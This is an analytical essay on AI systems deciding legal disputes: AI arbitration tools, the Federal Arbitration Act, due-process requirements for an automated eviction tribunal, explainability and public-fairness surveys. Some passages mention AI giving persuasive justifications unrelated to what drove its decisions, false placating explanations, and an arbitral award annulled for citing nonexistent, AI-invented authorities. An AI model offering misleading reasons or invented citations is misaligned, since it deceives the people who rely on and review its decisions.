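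Another reason to keep human judges, whatever computers can do, is that when judges change the law, people know who did it. Judges hold office by appointment or election, their colleagues can dissent in public, and a higher court or a legislature can often undo their changes. Posner likewise says this surrounding structure would be difficult to replicate artificially. Lederer would have done better to base his claim on who has the authority to change the law than on the limits of computers, which have changed a lot since 2019.

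Crootof worried that writing rules into software would make them harder to change, which she calls "technological–legal lock-in". Language models ease this worry somewhat, since a court could give one a new rule in a sentence. But whoever writes that sentence, who may be a technician or a contractor, is then changing the law.

The law often changes in cases that looked settled, so sending only settled questions to machines wouldn't avoid the problem. In *Javins v. First National Realty* (1970), a landlord in Washington, D.C. was trying to evict tenants for unpaid rent, and the trial court refused to hear evidence that the building violated the housing code. The federal appeals court reversed, holding that a lease on housing covered by the code includes a promise to keep the home habitable, so the tenants could use the violations as a defense. A machine that applied the older law perfectly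 would have evicted them. A right of appeal to a human judge would help only if somebody realized the case was worth appealing, and in Lederer's example hardly any tenants have a lawyer to tell them so.

### Machines as arbitrators

In the United States, the move toward machine decisions has gone furthest in arbitration, a private process in which two sides agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute instead of a court. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator the first tool a major arbitration body has used to generate decisions, called awards. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, and then on examples labelled by experts.

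The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes a tool for disputes between two parties who both choose to use it and who submit only documents, so it never has to judge whether a witness is lying. The parties first check the AI's summary of their submissions. The AI then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it, revises it if necessary and signs it. In this report's terms, that is decision support, provided the arbitrator actually reviews the draft.

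According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that many lawyers were excited about it but reluctant to go first. That month the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a simulator that one party can use alone to see how an arbitrator might decide its case. The simulator covers only construction disputes, but a tenant could use a similar tool before deciding whether to fight an eviction.

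Other developers want to remove the human altogether. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe Arbitrus, a system they are selling. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

A customer might have trouble enforcing the result. Writing in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2026), the Boston lawyer David Evans argues that courts can't confirm an award made without a human under the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that lets a winner turn an award into a court judgment. In 1925, he says, an "arbitrator" meant a person. The act also lets courts throw out awards for corruption, partiality or misconduct, terms he thinks make sense only for people. Two companies may still agree to accept a machine's decision, but the winner would have to rely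 on that contract instead of the act's procedure for confirming awards.

Other scholars disagree. Evans reports that Imre Szalai reads the act flexibly, because the merchants who promoted it wanted quick and cheap decisions of their own choosing, and that Dimitrios Ioannidis finds nothing in federal law that forbids an AI arbitrator. David Horton agrees with Evans that the act covers only decisions by a person, but concludes that each state may therefore decide whether to allow machines. Evans's point about the wording is serious. He also asserts that AI can't exercise judgment, but he does little to prove this, and his reading of the statute doesn't depend on it. If he is right about the statute, Congress could remove the obstacle by amending it, however good or bad the machines are.

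Evans thinks the American Arbitration Association's tool probably complies, because a human makes the final decision, but he adds that the review has to be real. A Québec case shows why. In August 2025, an arbitrator dismissed a claim in an award that, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that didn't exist. The Québec Superior Court annulled the arbitrator's award in 2026. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* explains that the court found that relying on invented authorities had undermined the process the parties had chosen, but didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI.

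Evans considers a review real only if the arbitrator has the time, expertise and information to evaluate the machine's draft and is free to reject it. Time may be the hardest of these to protect. Quinn Emanuel reports that the American Arbitration Association claims cost savings of 35–45% over ordinary documents-only arbitration, and some of that presumably comes from arbitrators spending fewer hours on each case.

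## Due process, transparency and public acceptance

Companies that sign up for an AI arbitrator agree to accept its decision, but courts also bind people who have made no such agreement. A court that replaced a judge with a machine would therefore have to give the loser some other reason to accept the result. Lederer hasn't set out what that would take. He has written about unexplainable AI, defendants who must challenge evidence produced by a machine and, briefly, what the public will accept, but mostly with a human judge still in charge, so applying this work to an automated court takes some inference.

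### Secret code and unexplainable models

Lederer warned in 2020 that it may be impossible to find out how an algorithm reached its conclusion, which could describe two different problems. The first is secrecy. Northpointe knew how COMPAS weighed a defendant's answers but wouldn't say, and a court or legislature could have fixed that by ordering it to publish the method. The second is opacity, which publication wouldn't fix because even the people who built the system can't explain its answers. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) point out in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that knowing a system's training data and what its developers trained it to optimize doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret its results.

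Suppose an automated tribunal uses a points system to decide whether a tenant had a good reason for not paying rent. It gives three points for a written complaint about the heating and two for a photograph of the broken boiler. If the points are secret, publishing them is enough to show the tenant that she would have won with a photograph. Now suppose the tribunal uses a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. If those numbers were published, she would have a very long list, and no single number in it would represent the photograph.

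She could ask the tribunal to rerun her case with the photograph added. Chen and colleagues note that understanding an algorithm's decision often requires knowing how the result would change if the facts changed. A rerun shows this for one fact at a time. It wouldn't show whether the photograph mattered for a legally acceptable reason, since the result might change only because tenants who attach any file do better.

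Language models, which hardly figured in this debate in 2020, can give reasons for their decisions when asked. Those reasons may be good, but a model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with what drove its decision, so a court can't treat the text as a record of how the model decided.

A court could avoid opacity by choosing a system simple enough to show which facts counted and by how much. Such a system may be nearly as accurate when the input is a handful of facts, as with risk scores, but a points system can't process a tenant's letter. Chen and colleagues describe a compromise in which developers keep the neural network for its accuracy and explain it with a simpler model that approximates it. The explanation is unreliable whenever the two models give different results, and the tenant can't tell whether that happened in her case.

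### Judges who don't give reasons

Judges can be opaque too. In his 2022 Social Impact Review essay, Lederer writes that human sentencing often "defies explanation or adequate justification". Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age?* makes a similar point about human decisions, and quotes the researcher Cristopher Moore, who says courts should use AI if it makes the system more transparent and accountable. If a judge can send someone to prison without giving reasons, it seems odd to require reasons from an AI system that handles unpaid rent cases.

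The reply shows that courts sometimes manage without explanations, but not that they should. Lederer lists sentences imposed without explanation among the faults of the present system, and a machine that couldn't explain itself would have the same fault. In Germany, by contrast, criminal judges must write a detailed judgment saying which evidence convinced them and why, and a higher court will reverse them if the explanation contradicts itself or leaves too much out, according to Gless and colleagues.

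A higher court can also send a case back to a judge who gave no reasons and ask for them. The judge may well make up an explanation afterward, but it is a public commitment that lawyers can quote to him in later cases. With a machine, testers can rerun cases to look for bias, so opacity is less of a problem for someone auditing the court than for the tenant who wants to know why she lost.

### A tenant before an automated tribunal

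Lederer told the Ninth Judicial Circuit Court of Florida that technology could improve on today's eviction courts, but he didn't say what procedure the tenant should get. If an automated tribunal evicts the tenant in the earlier example, who stopped paying because the heating failed, due process applies because a government order is taking her home. The government can't avoid its duties by handing the decision to software.

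In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden they would place on the government. The possible loss of a home weighs heavily. The court would also have to measure the risk of error on real eviction cases, with their missing documents and badly written answers, instead of relying on the vendor's figure.

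The tenant first needs timely notice of the case and of what the landlord alleges. In *Greene v. Lindsey* (1982), the Supreme Court held that posting eviction papers on apartment doors in a Louisville housing project was inadequate, because process servers knew that others often tore them down. An email that goes to a spam folder raises much the same problem. If the heating failure helps her only when she reported it in writing, she also needs to know that before she answers. After the decision, a statement that the tribunal found no written complaint would give her something to dispute, unlike a statement that the landlord's claim scored 0.87.

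She also needs a real chance to respond. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about people losing welfare benefits, the Supreme Court said written submissions were unrealistic for most recipients, who often couldn't write effectively or get professional help. A text box on a website has the same weakness. A program that asked her about the apartment would do better, but only if her answers could change the result.

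In *Lindsey v. Normet* (1972), an eviction case from Oregon, the Supreme Court said that due process doesn't require an appeal after a full and fair trial. A state relying on this would have to show that the automated proceeding was such a trial, which would be a bold claim. It would be safer to delay the eviction until a human judge has heard the case afresh, because a judge who read only the machine's summary wouldn't learn about the heating if the summary left it out.

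In an October 2026 paper, Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath propose a way to identify where in a court's workflow high-performing models could be used without violating due process (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging*, 2026). In eviction cases, the most likely uses would be tasks such as translating the papers or calculating the unpaid rent, where the tenant or a clerk could spot and correct a mistake. Using a model to decide whether the tenant is telling the truth about the heating would be much harder to justify.

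### Evidence from a machine and decisions by one

Lederer's 2024 paper with Gless and Weigend gives more detail on a person's ability to challenge a machine, but it concerns criminal trials in which the machine supplies evidence and people decide. Gless and colleagues say that the defense should be able to get information about a device's design, sensors and basic programming, but they doubt that this will help much. Defense lawyers need experts to test such devices, and those experts are rare and expensive. In an important civil case, an investor may pay for an expert in return for a share of the winnings, but criminal defendants have no such backers. A defendant who does find an expert still faces the black-box problem.

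Cross-examination doesn't fill the gap. The Sixth Amendment lets defendants confront the witnesses against them, but Gless and colleagues expect the Supreme Court's conservative justices to apply it only to statements by people. The Santa Fe Institute article calls an opaque system "an accuser the defendant cannot face".

Testing devices before they go on sale would help only partly. Gless and colleagues imagine a driver whose car reported that she was steering erratically. She replies that the road had no markings and that the car mistook the left-hand roadside for the center line. A certificate could show that the system is generally reliable, but not whether she is right about that road.

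They recommend that American judges appoint neutral experts more often, as German courts do, and question them before the parties' lawyers do. They also draft a new rule of evidence, Rule 403A, which would require a court to exclude data from a technological source if nobody can reasonably determine its reliability and accuracy. The rule is stricter than Lederer's 2022 test because, unlike that test, it gives a tool no credit for the chance that it will improve.

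This doesn't all apply directly to an automated tribunal. Litigants have no right to cross-examine a human judge, but if they distrust one, they can ask for another or appeal. The tenant should therefore object that she may have no substitute for those remedies, rather than that she can't cross-examine the machine. Reliability, the subject of Rule 403A, also isn't enough to make a good judge. A breath-test machine, for example, can be very accurate without being fit to decide whether a driver is guilty.

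Still, the rule suggests a minimum standard. If a machine's output should be kept even from a judge who could discount it, because nobody can tell whether the machine is reliable, then a court can hardly let that machine decide a case alone.

### Decisions reserved for humans

Even a machine that met every requirement discussed so far could face the objection that some decisions belong to people. Lederer mentions this objection in his 2022 Social Impact Review essay but doesn't say whether he shares it when it comes to courts. In discussing weapons that fire without human approval, he notes the moral objection that machines shouldn't decide to take a life, sets it aside without rejecting it, and compares the machine's likely mistakes with those of an exhausted soldier. That suggests he doesn't find the objection decisive. His 2019 remark that human judges are irreplaceable doesn't settle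 the matter, because it rested on his doubt that computers could change the law adequately.

Chen and colleagues describe two versions of the objection from legal philosophy. Lon Fuller thought the distinguishing feature of adjudication is that the people affected take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. On his view, a machine that can't respond to reasons isn't adjudicating. Jeremy Waldron argues that law treats people with respect by letting them present their own view of how a rule applies to them. Both arguments make a strong case for a hearing in which what the tenant says can affect the outcome, but a weaker case for a human listener, particularly now that language models can answer an argument point by point, whether or not they understand it as a person would.

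Responsibility may be a better reason for keeping humans. Someone who takes away years of another person's life ought to have to answer for it, and a machine can't do that in any ordinary sense. This argument seems persuasive for a prison sentence and excessive for a refund on a lost parcel, with evictions somewhere in between. Lederer's three questions can't be used to separate these cases, because they cover only how accurate and fair a machine's decisions are likely to be compared with people's.

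### Whether people would see it as fair

Lederer's 2021 article on courtroom technology reviewed, among other things, public acceptance of virtual hearings. Accepting a human judge on a screen doesn't imply accepting a machine as the judge. The 2024 paper expresses more concern, warning that courts could lose public acceptance if people conclude that unreliable machines decide cases.

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues tested how people would see a machine judge. A sample of 1,710 people, chosen to represent the US population, each read one story in which a man called John Smith sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. The stories described both the human and the algorithm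 as highly competent.

On average, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow. The gap between human and algorithm wasn't significantly larger when a prison sentence was at stake than when the dispute was over a camera.

A second experiment, in March 2021, tested only the bail story, with 5,086 people. Human judges were rated 0.58 points fairer than algorithms, while a hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning by 0.30. The researchers found no evidence that either helped a human judge more than an algorithm. An algorithm with both was rated about as fair as a human with neither, though a human with both still did better. The result is therefore most encouraging for disputes that officials now decide on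 paper without much explanation, and less so for evictions, where the tenant can usually see a judge, if only for a few minutes.

Chen and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the decision-makers. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective explained 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice explained only 2%. These estimates depend on a strong assumption, because the researchers couldn't assign beliefs at random. If the estimates are roughly right, people might accept a machine with a good record even if it seemed no more sympathetic. But the participants had only read about someone else losing, and they did so before ChatGPT was released, so attitudes may have moved in either direction since.

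A machine could be unfair even if everyone considered it fair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could add long hearings that never affect the outcome, or false explanations that placate people. A tribunal could record the tenant's account of the heating, thank her and then ignore it, and a survey might still show that the hearing made the process seem fairer. People might also distrust a machine that makes fewer errors than the judge it replaced. To find out whether the hearings affected outcomes, someone would have to rerun past cases without the tenants' testimony and see whether tenants with good defenses lost more often.
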